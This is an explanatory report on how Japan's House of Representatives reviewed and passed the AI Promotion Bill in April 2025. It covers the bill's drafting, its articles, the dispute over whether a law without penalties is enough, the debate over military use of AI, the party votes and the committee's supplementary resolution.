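# The Japanese lower house's review of the AI Promotion Bill, April 2025

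## The bill and how the lower house handled it

In April 2025 the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), passed the AI Promotion Bill, the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. The bill set up a cabinet-level body to direct AI policy and required a national AI plan, but contained no penalties. The Cabinet Committee, the standing committee that examined it, approved it with a fifteen-point resolution, and the full house passed it on 24 April. *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm White & Case, contrasts the law with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes wide-ranging obligations and heavy fines. The main dispute over the bill was whether a law without penalties is enough. In November 2026 the government outlined an amendment that would add duties and penalties.

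### From expert panels to a bill

The government set up the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, in 2023, and added an AI study group in August 2024 to consider the legal framework. Matsuo Yutaka, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The council's members included academics, a lawyer and the president of the cloud company Sakura Internet. Murakami Akiko, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, was Matsuo's deputy in the study group. The group's other members came from law faculties, law firms, Fujitsu, the business federation Keidanren, software and deep-learning trade bodies, and an association of consumer advisers.

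The two panels presented a draft interim report in December 2024 and met jointly for half an hour on the 26th of that month, according to the minutes in *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) from 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office, the ministry that ran the process). After a month of public comment, the panels revised the text and met again for half an hour on 4 February 2025, the date of the interim report, according to the minutes in 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

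By then officials had been drafting for months. 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024) is a November 2024 briefing paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the office that vets government bills before the cabinet adopts them. It already has the eventual title, marked as provisional, and a section on why AI needs its own law. Its table of contents lists general provisions, basic measures, a "strategy" and a "strategy headquarters", in that order, with empty circles as placeholders for the names of the last two. The final law follows the same order.

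Kiuchi Minoru, the minister of state for science and technology policy, gave the panels more of the credit. He told the council in June 2025 that the government had submitted the bill on the basis of the February report, according to 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The two accounts are partly compatible. The study group had been meeting since August, so the drafters could have drawn on its discussions. But the public comments arrived after officials had settled the basic design, and could hardly have changed it unless the government had been willing to start again.

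The cabinet submitted the bill to the House of Representatives on 28 February 2025, according to the *Japan* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. That was a little over three weeks after the interim report.

### The government's reasons

In a one-page summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, the Cabinet Office argued that Japan needed a new law because it was behind in developing and using AI and because much of the public was uneasy about the technology.

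For the first, it cited Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024, which ranked Japan 12th in private AI investment in 2023, at about $0.7 billion. The United States ranked first with $67.2 billion, followed by China with $7.8 billion and the United Kingdom with $3.8 billion. The remaining figures came from a communications ministry survey on the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), conducted for its 2024 white paper, and from the accounting firm KPMG's survey on trust and regulation for *Trust in AI: A Global Study 2023*.

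| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI (ministry) | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies using generative AI in their work (ministry) | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules and laws make AI safe to use (KPMG) | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation (KPMG) | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

From this the Cabinet Office concluded that the criminal code and industry-specific laws were not enough, and that Japan needed another law to encourage innovation while responding to risks. It wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and Japan's legal system to become a model for other countries.

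The numbers on use and investment reasonably support spending on computing power, research and skills. The numbers on trust fit less well with a bill without penalties, since on their face they support regulation. The two sets of numbers could be reconciled if people avoid AI because they do not trust the rules, since reassuring them would then also raise use. Japan ranks last of the four countries on both trust and use, and China ranks first, which is consistent with this explanation. But Americans had less confidence in their rules than Germans did and used generative AI more, so the comparison is weak evidence. The 77% figure, as the Cabinet Office presented it, also does not show what sort of regulation people had in mind. Someone who wanted published guidelines and someone who wanted fines could both have answered yes.

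### What was in the bill

The bill had four chapters and 28 articles. Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), the government's bilingual text of the enacted law, matches 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案要綱*, the summary of the bill as submitted, article by article, so the Diet left the substance of the cabinet's bill unchanged.

Chapter I (Articles 1 to 10) sets out the bill's purpose and principles and lists who is responsible for what. It defines "AI-related technology" very broadly, as the technology needed to reproduce human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means, together with the information systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. The bill does not sort AI systems by size, purpose or danger, so a spam filter and the most capable language model fall under the same provisions.

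Article 3 sets out the bill's principles. Japan should keep the ability to do AI research at home and make its AI industry more competitive, because the technology matters to the economy and national security. The committee's argument about military AI began with this reference to security. Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use. The state must take steps to ensure transparency and proper conduct, because misuse of AI could encourage crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Japan should also try to take a leading part in international cooperation.

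Under the bill, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities, other research bodies and citizens are to "endeavour" to do so. Businesses include anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in their business. There is no penalty for failing to cooperate, and how much "must" obliges a company to do was one of the points in dispute.

Chapter II (Articles 11 to 17) lists the state's own tasks. Most are meant to promote AI: funding research through to practical use, opening large computing facilities and datasets to researchers and companies, training specialists, educating the public and helping to write international norms. Two articles deal with risk. Under Article 13, the state is to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms. Under Article 16, it is to analyse cases in which wrongful or improper use of AI has infringed people's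 rights, work out countermeasures and, based on its findings, give guidance and advice to businesses and others.

Chapter III is a single article on the AI Basic Plan, the government-wide plan for AI policy. The AI Strategy Headquarters drafts the plan, the prime minister asks the cabinet to approve it, and the prime minister then publishes it without delay. Chapter IV has ten articles on the headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters can ask ministries, local governments and public agencies for documents and explanations, and when there is a particular need it can ask anyone else for help.

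The bill's supplementary provisions require the government to examine how the law is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take whatever measures it then finds necessary. They set no deadline or target date for this review. In the same session, by contrast, the opposition got the target for reviewing a whistleblower-protection law cut from five years to three.

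### How a government bill moves through the lower house

After the cabinet submits a bill, the lower house refers it to the standing committee that covers the subject. If the parties consider the bill important, the minister first explains it to the full house and takes questions. Most of the detailed work happens in committee, where the minister sets out the bill's purpose and members then question ministers and senior officials, with speaking time divided among the parties. The committee may also call expert witnesses (*sankōnin*), usually academics, lawyers or people from the industry concerned. When questioning ends, parties can state their reasons for supporting or opposing the bill, and the committee votes. Its chair reports the result to the full house, which votes on whether to pass the bill and send it to the House of Councillors, the upper house, for a similar review.

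After approving a bill, a committee often immediately adopts a supplementary resolution (*futai ketsugi*) stating how it wants the government to apply the new law. The resolution does not alter the text of the bill, and no court can enforce it. Its force is political, because the responsible minister normally replies that the government will respect it, and members can later ask what the government has done about each point. The resolution on the AI bill, 衆議院内閣委員会's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), opens with the standard instruction that the government observe the points that follow when it implements the law.

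These resolutions give an opposition party an easy way to put objections on record without voting against a bill. 立憲民主党's *国会レポート2025* (2025), the annual Diet report of the Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), the largest opposition party, describes the CDP doing this repeatedly. The party listed its concerns about child care, identity numbers, broadcasting or telecoms, had them put into a resolution and voted for the bill.

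### A government short of a majority

In April 2025 the opposition could bargain with its votes as well as with resolutions, because the ruling coalition of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its smaller partner Komeito had lost its lower-house majority in the election of 27 October 2024. The coalition held 215 of the 465 seats (191 for the LDP, 24 for Komeito), 18 short of a majority. The CDP had gained 50 seats and held 148. Nippon Ishin no Kai, a centre-right party based in Osaka, had 38 and the Democratic Party for the People 28. When the new house chose a prime minister in November, no candidate won a majority on the first ballot, and Ishiba Shigeru of the LDP won a run-off against the CDP's leader, Noda Yoshihiko.

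Ishiba's government therefore needed opposition votes, or at least abstentions, to pass the AI bill. Any one of those three opposition parties was large enough to make up the difference. The coalition kept its majority in the upper house until the July 2025 election, after the bill had become law, so the lower house was the only chamber where the opposition parties, acting together, could have stopped the bill or insisted on changes.

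The CDP did insist on changes to other bills in the regular session of 2025, which ran from 24 January to 22 June. The 立憲民主党 report counts 24 CDP amendments to government bills across the two houses, ten of them successful. One added protection for the secrecy of communications to the government's bills on active cyber defence. The CDP had similar complaints about the AI bill, which did not spell out the principle that AI should be centred on human beings, or any measures against deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people), including images of children. But the party settled for a supplementary resolution on these and other points and supported the bill. Its report does not explain why the party asked for less on this bill, although the account of the bill opens by agreeing with the government that Japan was behind in AI and that many people were anxious about the technology.

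### The calendar

Kiuchi was the minister who answered for the bill. In committee a Defence Ministry official replied to some of the questions about drones.

Japan Press Weekly, an English-language news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, reported in *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) that the committee voted on 18 April, seven weeks after the bill arrived. The copy of the resolution on the prime minister's office website is dated 24 April, although a committee normally adopts such a resolution straight after its vote. The earlier date is the better one for the vote because Japan Press Weekly published its report on 20 April. The full house voted on 24 April, and whoever prepared the government's copy probably used that date for the resolution as well.

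The upper house took up the bill in plenary session on 16 May and passed it on 28 May, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025), with more than three weeks of the session left. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, and the first two chapters, on general provisions and basic measures, took effect the same day. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters required a cabinet order to take effect, and the Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, according to 内閣府's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025).

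## The dispute over binding rules

Whether the AI Promotion Bill was binding depends on what "binding" means. Laws that regulate an industry usually impose duties on companies, let officials investigate them and order them to change what they do, and punish those that disobey. They combine these powers because a duty achieves little unless officials can find out who is breaking it and act against them. The bill included a duty and a loose form of investigation, but no power to issue orders and no penalties.

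### What the bill asked of companies

Article 7 is in substance the only article that addresses companies, as One Asia Lawyers Group pointed out in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter for businesses. Besides the duty to cooperate, the article gives companies a softer duty to try to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI.

The government deliberately used "must" in the duty of businesses to cooperate. In a fuller version of its November briefing paper, given to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in January 2025, the Cabinet Office explained that the bill should expressly require businesses to cooperate because they connect research to everyday life. This explanation does not cover what would happen to a company that refused.

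It is also unclear what companies must cooperate with. Article 7 refers to the government's measures under Article 4, which promote the development and use of AI. These clearly include a training programme, but less clearly a request for a company's safety records. However, Article 16 treats the study of harmful cases as research that helps to promote AI, so the government can reasonably argue that the duty covers such requests too.

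In *AI新法を読み解く*, a newsletter published on 2 April 2025 while the lower house was reviewing the bill, Fukuoka Shinnosuke, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, noted that the duty to cooperate was worded more strongly than citizens' duties in older framework laws such as the Basic Act on Education. Fukuoka concluded, however, that without a penalty it remained a statement of principle.

Article 13 makes the state responsible for guidelines. The Cabinet Office had in mind the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan had led. It reasoned that because these norms do not require governments to compel anyone, non-binding guidelines would be an acceptable response. That shows only that guidelines were permitted, since Japan was equally free to choose something stronger.

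In Fukuoka's view, Article 13 gave a legal basis to guidelines that already existed, such as the government's AI Guidelines for Business. A company that disregards these guidelines does not violate an order or owe a fine. However, One Asia Lawyers Group warned its readers not to take the lack of penalties as permission to do nothing, because the business guidelines and those that the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted in December 2025 had together become the working standard of conduct.

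Article 16 is the closest the bill comes to a power to investigate. It requires the state to study harmful cases, but gives officials no power to demand records, enter an office or question staff. A headline in the newspaper Nikkei on 28 May 2025 overstated this as a "right to investigate" (*chōsaken*) businesses that misuse AI. The Cabinet Office expected to collect information through surveys, for example, and planned to use the headquarters' power under Article 25 to ask outsiders for help with such things as hearing from experts. In each case officials can ask a company for information and remind it of its duty under Article 7, but cannot compel it to answer.

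After an investigation, the state is to give guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, guidance works only through voluntary cooperation, and Article 32 forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining to follow it. "Other necessary measures" is a weak basis for shutting down a service, since officials in Japan generally need specific legal authority to restrict a business. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing on the bill, *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025), called the text "unexpectedly short and abstract".

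### Whether the government could name companies

Some press reports treated publishing a company's name as the law's sanction. TechRound, a British technology news site, described yearly reviews of whether "naming alone" kept harm in check, and said officials might ask an operator to pause a service. The bill's articles on companies' duties and the state's measures do not mention naming or suspension, and its review clause sets no yearly schedule.

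Fukuoka thought it conceivable that the state would use Article 16 to publish the names of malicious businesses and so protect the public. The article's wording gives this idea some support, since it lets the state provide information to businesses "and other people", which could include everyone. The Cabinet Office said the article's measures would include new policies to promote AI, reviews of existing systems, and warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights. It did not list naming businesses, though it would be hard to write a useful warning about a particular service without doing so.

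So the government could probably name a company in some circumstances, but only by interpreting a general phrase. An express clause could have stated when officials may publish a name and what chance the company has to respond first. Without one, the government has a stronger legal basis for naming a company to warn people than for naming it as punishment for ignoring guidance. Such punishment would be hard to reconcile with the Administrative Procedure Act.

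### The case for leaving out penalties

The government's general approach came from the expert panels' interim report of February 2025. As Fukuoka summarised it, the state should combine laws with guidelines, respect companies' own initiative, and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with a problem.

**Existing laws already punish harm.** Someone who clones a voice to commit fraud can be punished under existing fraud law. The Cabinet Office gave this as an example of AI misuse in its January paper, along with an AI system trained to let novices write malware and a developer who knowingly trains a model on a pirate site and does nothing to prevent near-copies of existing works. Existing law handles the fraudster more easily than the developers, because the person who builds a tool may not be the person who does the harm.

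Nakayama Keita of Waseda University criticised the Act on this point in a 2025 conference paper, *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*. The Act does not settle whether the developer, the business or the owner is responsible if an AI product injures someone. The premise is true of many harms, but it leaves the makers of AI tools uncertain about their liability.

Fukuoka's main argument was that one law with a single set of penalties would not suit every sector. Japan can regulate medical AI through its law on drugs and medical devices, and AI in cars through the Road Transport Vehicle Act, where officials can weigh the interests involved more finely. Fukuoka therefore rejected the criticism that the bill would be ineffective without penalties, but conceded that some sector laws were behind on AI and needed updating. In Fukuoka's reading, that work would be covered by Article 10 of the bill, which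 requires the state to take necessary legislative measures.

The argument is convincing for cars and medical devices but much less so for chatbots and image generators, which people use for almost anything and which may have no sector regulator. The Cabinet Office also explained that it had written the bill's definition mainly with general-purpose AI in mind, not systems built for one task. The drafters were thus most concerned with AI that sector laws are least likely to cover.

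Okada Jun, a lawyer on the AI Strategy Council, argued in *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー* (2023), a paper for the council's second meeting, that rules in a fast-changing field easily go out of date and can obstruct innovation. The government can revise guidelines as the technology develops, but Okada did not think this ruled out binding law. Well-designed rules could protect people's rights and make the law more predictable for businesses, and Okada considered it unproductive to treat guidelines and binding law as an either/or choice.

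The Cabinet Office acknowledged that companies put AI into use while much about it is still uncertain, that this can create unexpected risks, and that international norms have not kept up. This is a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, such as a legal standard for image filters, which might be obsolete in a year. It is also a reason to want good information, and a requirement to answer the government's questions would not go out of date that quickly.

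One argument against heavy rules was that they would slow a country that is already behind. Taira Masaaki, the digital minister, told the panels in February 2025 that the government would keep to its aim of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. Fukuoka gave the chilling effect of penalties as one reason for leaving them out. Nakayama accepted that competitiveness was a legitimate concern, but argued that vague law can also deter innovation, because companies do not know what is legal or what precautions to take.

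The Cabinet Office cited another poll to support its view that anxiety was holding back AI use. In spring 2024, about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. The poll is weak evidence, since people who are already hopeful about AI are more likely to try it. But if the Cabinet Office was right, credible enforcement could help adoption as well as hinder it. How much a penalty would slow investment depends on its size and on what it punishes.

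All four premises are much stronger arguments against detailed rules on how to build and use AI, backed by heavy fines, than against a small penalty for refusing to give the government information. Such a penalty needs no sector-by-sector standards and would not go out of date. It also fits the interim report's principle, because voluntary cooperation has clearly failed when a company ignores official questions.

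### The objections and the government's answers

The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), an editorial of 11 March, argued that the bill departed from the government's earlier reluctance to legislate but still put development first. It urged the government and the parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective. The government had prepared most of its answers before the bill reached the Diet.

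#### Companies that ignore guidance

The government relied on businesses' duty to cooperate and on official advice. Kiuchi, the minister, still presented the policy this way after the bill became law. The Cabinet Office slides for his presentation of 30 July 2025 listed state guidelines that businesses would cooperate with, and state investigations along with guidance and advice.

This could work well with companies that value their relations with ministries or their public reputation, but not with companies that care about neither. The LDP's own panel on AI and Web3 came to a similar view a year after the lower-house vote, according to an Asia Today report that the Miami Herald carried in April 2026. The panel found that without penalties the government could do little to make uncooperative operators respond to requests for information, and asked it to study penalties for businesses that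 ignored them. The panel's proposal weakens the claim that the duty to cooperate was enough, though it does not show that the government was wrong to start without penalties.

In its resolution of 27 May 2025, which Nakayama quotes, the upper-house Cabinet Committee instead asked the government to protect companies' trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure.

#### Foreign providers

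The lower-house committee's resolution acknowledged that most generative AI services used in Japan are foreign. Article 7 does not distinguish between Japanese and foreign companies, so on paper an overseas provider has the same duty to cooperate. The Cabinet Office put much of its emphasis on international work because AI services cross borders. It wanted Japan to help write international norms, bring them quickly into its own guidelines and keep up with other countries' policies.

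Basing guidelines on voluntary norms is sensible, but the guidelines would still not bind companies. Penalties would not guarantee compliance either, since Japan would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country. They would have more effect on large foreign providers with Japanese subsidiaries and customers.

#### Deepfakes

The CDP complained about deepfake pornography, a danger the Cabinet Office had partly foreseen when it recognised fake images as a risk that earlier information technology did not pose. The Cabinet Office's remedies included transparency measures such as digital watermarks, which let people check whether an image came from an AI system. The criminal law would continue to apply to offenders.

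Watermarks help against a fake video of a politician, where the harm comes from people believing it. They do much less for someone whose face appears in a pornographic image, because the image can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake.

#### Copyright

The Cabinet Office's pirate-site example indicates that it expected Article 16 to cover some cases of AI training. The office also suggested that developers could tell the people concerned how they collect data. But the bill gave copyright owners no new claim against a developer and no way to find out what was in its training data, so they would still have to rely on copyright law. The LDP panel later asked the government to take a more active approach to operators that repeatedly generate infringing content.

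#### The European comparison

*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a draft by members of an LDP working group, had asked whether Japan needed binding rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models. It described Europe, the United States and China as moving towards such rules. The EU's AI Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and gives developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks extra duties to assess and reduce those risks. The American executive order of October 2023 bound federal agencies and set no penalties for private companies.

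The government chose not to follow the European approach. Fukuoka saw the two laws' basic directions as broadly similar, although the EU's law aims to protect fundamental rights and the Japanese bill aims at better lives and economic growth. Their enforcement, however, differs greatly. This comparison gives critics of the bill only limited help, because Japan had options between no penalties and the EU's fines of up to 7% of turnover. For instance, it could have required companies to report serious incidents and fined those that did not.

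### A company that refuses to answer

Suppose a company offers an image generator, and users make sexual images of real people with it. Victims complain to the government. Officials want to know whether the company blocks such requests, how many complaints it has had and whether it removes the images.

Article 16 clearly lets officials look into the case, since people's rights have already been infringed. They can test the service, talk to victims and collect information from other ministries. They can also send the company written questions, but the company does not reply.

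A company that doesn't answer the government's questions in an investigation has arguably broken its duty to cooperate under Article 7. The government can remind the company of this duty and ask again, but cannot search its offices, compel it to hand over records or fine it for not answering. If the facts the government needs are in the company's internal logs, the investigation may stall.

Officials may still have learnt enough from their own tests to advise the company to reject requests for sexual images of real people. They could point to the guidelines under Article 13 as the standard to meet. The company can decline this advice too. The bill gives the government no power to order it to install a filter or suspend the service.

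The government can then warn the public. On Fukuoka's reading of Article 16, it might name the company, and a well-known business could lose customers and advertisers as a result. An obscure website that exists to make such images has less reputation to lose, and the publicity might bring it new users.

The police can investigate under other laws, such as those on defamation and the distribution of obscene material. They do not need the company to cooperate with the AI Strategy Headquarters, because they can ask a court for a warrant. But they have to suspect a specific offence, and the most obvious suspect may be the user who made or shared the image. Prosecuting that user would not by itself make the company change its product.

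If the service stays online, the government's remaining option is to seek a change in the law. Under Article 16, the state is to work out countermeasures from the cases it studies, and the Cabinet Office meant the bill's review clause to allow new legislation if risks emerged after the law took effect. The government began seeking such a change in November 2026.

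## Military use and the April votes

Before the Cabinet Committee voted on the AI Promotion Bill on 18 April 2025, Shiokawa Tetsuya of the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) called on the government to ban military AI. This account comes from Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the JCP. It gives Shiokawa's argument at length but each official's reply in a sentence, so the officials may have said more than it reports. Only the Diet's minutes could confirm their exact wording, but the substance of their replies can be partly checked against the Defence Ministry's own documents.

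### Shiokawa's questions

Shiokawa began with the bill's basic principles, which describe AI as important for security. In the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, the phrase appears beside economic aims and does not mention weapons, and "security" in Japanese policy often covers technology and supply chains as well as armed forces. But the principle does not exclude military use, and Shiokawa gave an example of such use.

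In December 2023 Japan and the United States agreed to jointly research AI for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighters. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, one of Japan's main defence contractors, had presented a concept for such aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Shiokawa called this a dangerous development. Kegoya Masanori, the Defence Ministry's deputy director general for cyber security and information technology, replied that the drone's capabilities were still undecided.

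Kegoya's reply may well have been accurate, since Mitsubishi's concept is evidence of what a contractor thought it could build, not of what the government had ordered. But the reply did not rule out an armed aircraft. If the ministry had wanted to reassure Shiokawa, it could have said the drone would carry no weapons.

Shiokawa then discussed an American drone flown by AI, which the US Air Force had designated a "fighter" in March 2025. According to Shiokawa, its AI performed tasks such as selecting targets autonomously, supposedly under rough human instructions. Shiokawa called it unacceptable for Japan, which renounces war in Article 9 of its constitution, to develop such technology with the United States, and demanded a ban on AI in deadly weapons.

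The constitutional argument is more about Japan's armed forces in general than about AI. Successive governments have interpreted Article 9 as allowing the force needed for self-defence, and Japan already flies crewed fighters armed with missiles on that basis. The JCP rejects this interpretation. Anyone who accepts the government's interpretation needs a separate reason to object to an AI drone, for example that no person might be in real control of the decision to kill.

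Kiuchi, the minister responsible for the bill, answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa said that the issue went beyond whether weapons were fully or partially autonomous, and that the government should declare that it would not use AI for military purposes at all.

### What the government ruled out

Shiokawa and Kiuchi were talking about three different bans. A ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons would cover machines that choose and attack targets without human control. A ban on AI in lethal weapons would also cover an armed drone whose AI picks out targets for a person to approve. A ban on all military AI would also cover unarmed systems and office software.

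| Military use of AI | Ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons | Ban on AI in lethal weapons | Ban on all military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that chooses and attacks targets without human control | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Armed drone whose AI proposes targets for a person to approve | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Unarmed drone that uses AI to search for ships | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
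| Software that schedules aircraft maintenance | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

A ban on AI in lethal weapons would need to specify whether it covered headquarters software that recommends targets. Such software is not part of a weapon, but it may influence who gets killed as much as the software in a missile does.

Shiokawa had asked for a ban on AI in deadly weapons and then on all military AI, but Kiuchi ruled out only fully autonomous lethal weapons. His answer did not clearly exclude even the American drone, since a weapon that operates under human instructions, however rough, is arguably not fully autonomous. He also stated only what the government intended, which a later government could change without asking the Diet.

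The value of Kiuchi's assurance depends on how much human control a weapon needs before it stops being "fully" autonomous. In its June 2025 guideline on responsible AI, the Defence Ministry says research on AI equipment should be consistent with international discussions on autonomous weapons, including the principle of "appropriate" human involvement. A person who chooses a search area and a type of target before take-off is involved, but has far less control over whom the weapon kills than a person who approves every shot.

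To agree to a ban on all military AI, the government would have had to reverse its defence policy. The defence strategy and build-up plan that the cabinet adopted in December 2022 already called for AI in unmanned systems, command and intelligence, and decision support, as the Defence Ministry explained in its July 2024 basic policy on AI. The ministry argued that Japan had to adapt to new ways of fighting and use its personnel more efficiently as its population shrank and aged. It also pointed to American work on AI for command systems and to reports that China was strengthening its unmanned forces with AI.

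A ban on AI in lethal weapons would have been narrower, but it too would probably have cut into existing work. The June 2025 guideline lists these projects among the ministry's research on AI equipment:

- putting AI on unmanned aircraft (fiscal 2022 to 2027)
- a multipurpose unmanned surface vessel for combat support (fiscal 2024 to 2030)
- unmanned ground vehicles (fiscal 2025 to 2027)
- an unmanned underwater vehicle for long missions (fiscal 2019 to 2024)

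Not all of these are necessarily weapons. The aircraft project began before the agreement with the United States and well before the AI bill. In a later presentation, the ministry's aviation research institute described the goal as an unmanned aircraft whose AI would make air-combat decisions at least as well as a pilot. The AI's inputs include the number of guided missiles left, which suggests the aircraft would be armed. This goal conflicts with what Shiokawa wanted but does not contradict Kiuchi's statement about full autonomy, because the institute also wants the AI to cooperate properly with people.

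### Whether the bill mattered for weapons

The Defence Ministry was already working on military AI under its own policies, so defeating the bill would not have stopped that work. The bill could still help it indirectly by funding research and computing facilities that turn out to be useful for defence. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025) drew a much stronger connection, saying the law might lead to highly lethal AI weapons.

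The Japanese Communist Party (JCP) had a better argument for using the bill to limit military AI. On 27 May, the day before the final vote, Inoue Satoshi of the JCP told an upper-house committee that the bill should expressly ban the military use of AI. He cited a February speech in which Morishita Yasunori, chief of staff of the Ground Self-Defense Force (Japan's army), said that AI and unmanned technology would dramatically change how wars are fought and that the force would become more lethal. The government had just budgeted for the army's first attack drones.

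Inoue asked whether the ministry would let the army increase its lethality, as the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said he hoped both countries would. Kegoya replied that greater lethality would be one factor in reducing Japan's casualties. The answer was about the army in general and did not set policy on AI weapons, but it gives little reason to think that the ministry wanted to keep AI away from lethal force.

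The government could have offered to write Kiuchi's narrower assurance into the bill. That would have made it harder for a later government to abandon, and would have constrained the current government little if it really had no such plans. But the bill defined AI very broadly and did not define autonomy or human control. The drafters would have had to settle terms that governments were still discussing internationally, in a law written mainly for civilian technology. This is a fair reason to use a separate defence law, but it does not justify leaving the matter to the ministry, which can rewrite its own guideline.

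Military AI remained a priority after the bill passed. Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's government later requested 8.9 trillion yen (about $55.6 billion) for defence, with plans to use drones and AI, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

### The votes

In committee, the LDP, Komeito, the CDP and Nippon Ishin no Kai voted for the bill, according to Japan Press Weekly. The JCP and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing populist party, voted against. The Japan Press Weekly report does not mention the Democratic Party for the People (DPP).

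The DPP most likely voted yes on 18 April. In its list of the session's bills, 立憲民主党 (the CDP) names only Reiwa and the JCP as opponents in the full house vote on 24 April, and The Japan News reported that the DPP later supported the bill in the upper house. Japan Press Weekly's lists of parties are not always complete. It named only the JCP and Reiwa as opponents in the upper house, while the CDP's list adds a small party marked "N" and some other members.

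The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) also dates the lower house's approval to 24 April. The result was not close, since the JCP and Reiwa together had won only 17 of the 465 seats at the last election.

The lower house passed the bill without amendment, which was normal even though the government lacked a majority. According to the CDP's list, the house voted on 58 of the 59 government bills submitted in the regular session and amended 12. Two of those 12, one protecting whistleblowers and the other dealing with late payments to subcontractors, passed on the same day as the AI bill.

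The CDP probably did not propose an amendment to the AI bill in the lower house. Its annual report discusses the bill without mentioning one, although it describes failed amendments to other bills. For instance, the CDP and other opposition parties proposed an amendment to a disaster-relief bill, and when it failed, the CDP voted for the government's version with a resolution attached. The party could have done the same with the AI bill. Inoue's later demand for a ban on military use would have changed the bill's text, but Japan Press Weekly does not say that the JCP submitted a formal amendment.

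The upper house passed the bill on 28 May, making it law. The LDP, Komeito, the CDP, Ishin and the DPP voted in favour, and the JCP and Reiwa were again among the opponents.

### Why critics of the bill voted for it

The votes did not divide the parties by whether they wanted stronger rules for companies, and neither the JCP's vote nor Reiwa's should be counted as support for penalties. The JCP's reported objection was to military AI. Neither Japan Press Weekly nor the CDP's report gives Reiwa's reasons, and they are hard to infer from its vote alone, because Reiwa opposed 43 of the 58 government bills that reached a vote in the lower house. The JCP opposed 33 of them.

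The CDP wanted the bill to do more about risk. The gaps it named in its annual report included the lack of measures against deepfake pornography, but not military use or the absence of penalties.

The CDP's support for the bill fits how it voted on others. It opposed only six of the 58 bills, often saying that a bill would do harm. It voted against the bill on the Science Council of Japan because it feared damage to the academy's independence, and against a bill on the government's special accounts because that bill might let officials arbitrarily reduce transfers to the general budget. It criticized the AI bill for leaving things out. It is reasonable to vote for a bill that is a step in the right direction but too small, and to ask for more.

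The resolution was a modest gain for the CDP. Lower-house committees attached resolutions to 53 of the 58 bills, including some that the CDP opposed, so the party did not strictly have to support the AI bill to get one. Supporting it may have given the party more say over the wording, though the party does not claim this in its report.

The CDP would probably have achieved even less by voting no. Ishin's votes were enough to give the coalition a majority, so the CDP could not have blocked the bill by itself. To force a change, it would have had to persuade both Ishin and the DPP to withhold their support too. The Japan News and Japan Press Weekly report that Ishin supported the bill but do not explain why, and The Japan News gives no reason for the DPP's support in the upper house. Both parties were willing to pass a law without penalties, but they may have thought penalties were unnecessary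 or that they could be added later.

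## The committee's resolution and what followed

The Cabinet Committee attached a fifteen-point resolution when it approved the AI Promotion Bill, most likely on 18 April 2025, although the government's copy is dated 24 April.

### What the committee asked for

Much of the resolution is about promotion. In point 5, the Cabinet Committee noted that Japan relied on foreign services and that generative AI still had problems with output in Japanese. It asked the government and industry to do more to develop domestic services built on Japanese large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and to prepare the data for them. In points 6 to 8, it asked for fewer barriers to start-ups, more training and public money, and wider use of AI by national and local government. Under point 2, officials drawing up plans and guidelines should weigh the benefits of AI as well as minimise its risks.

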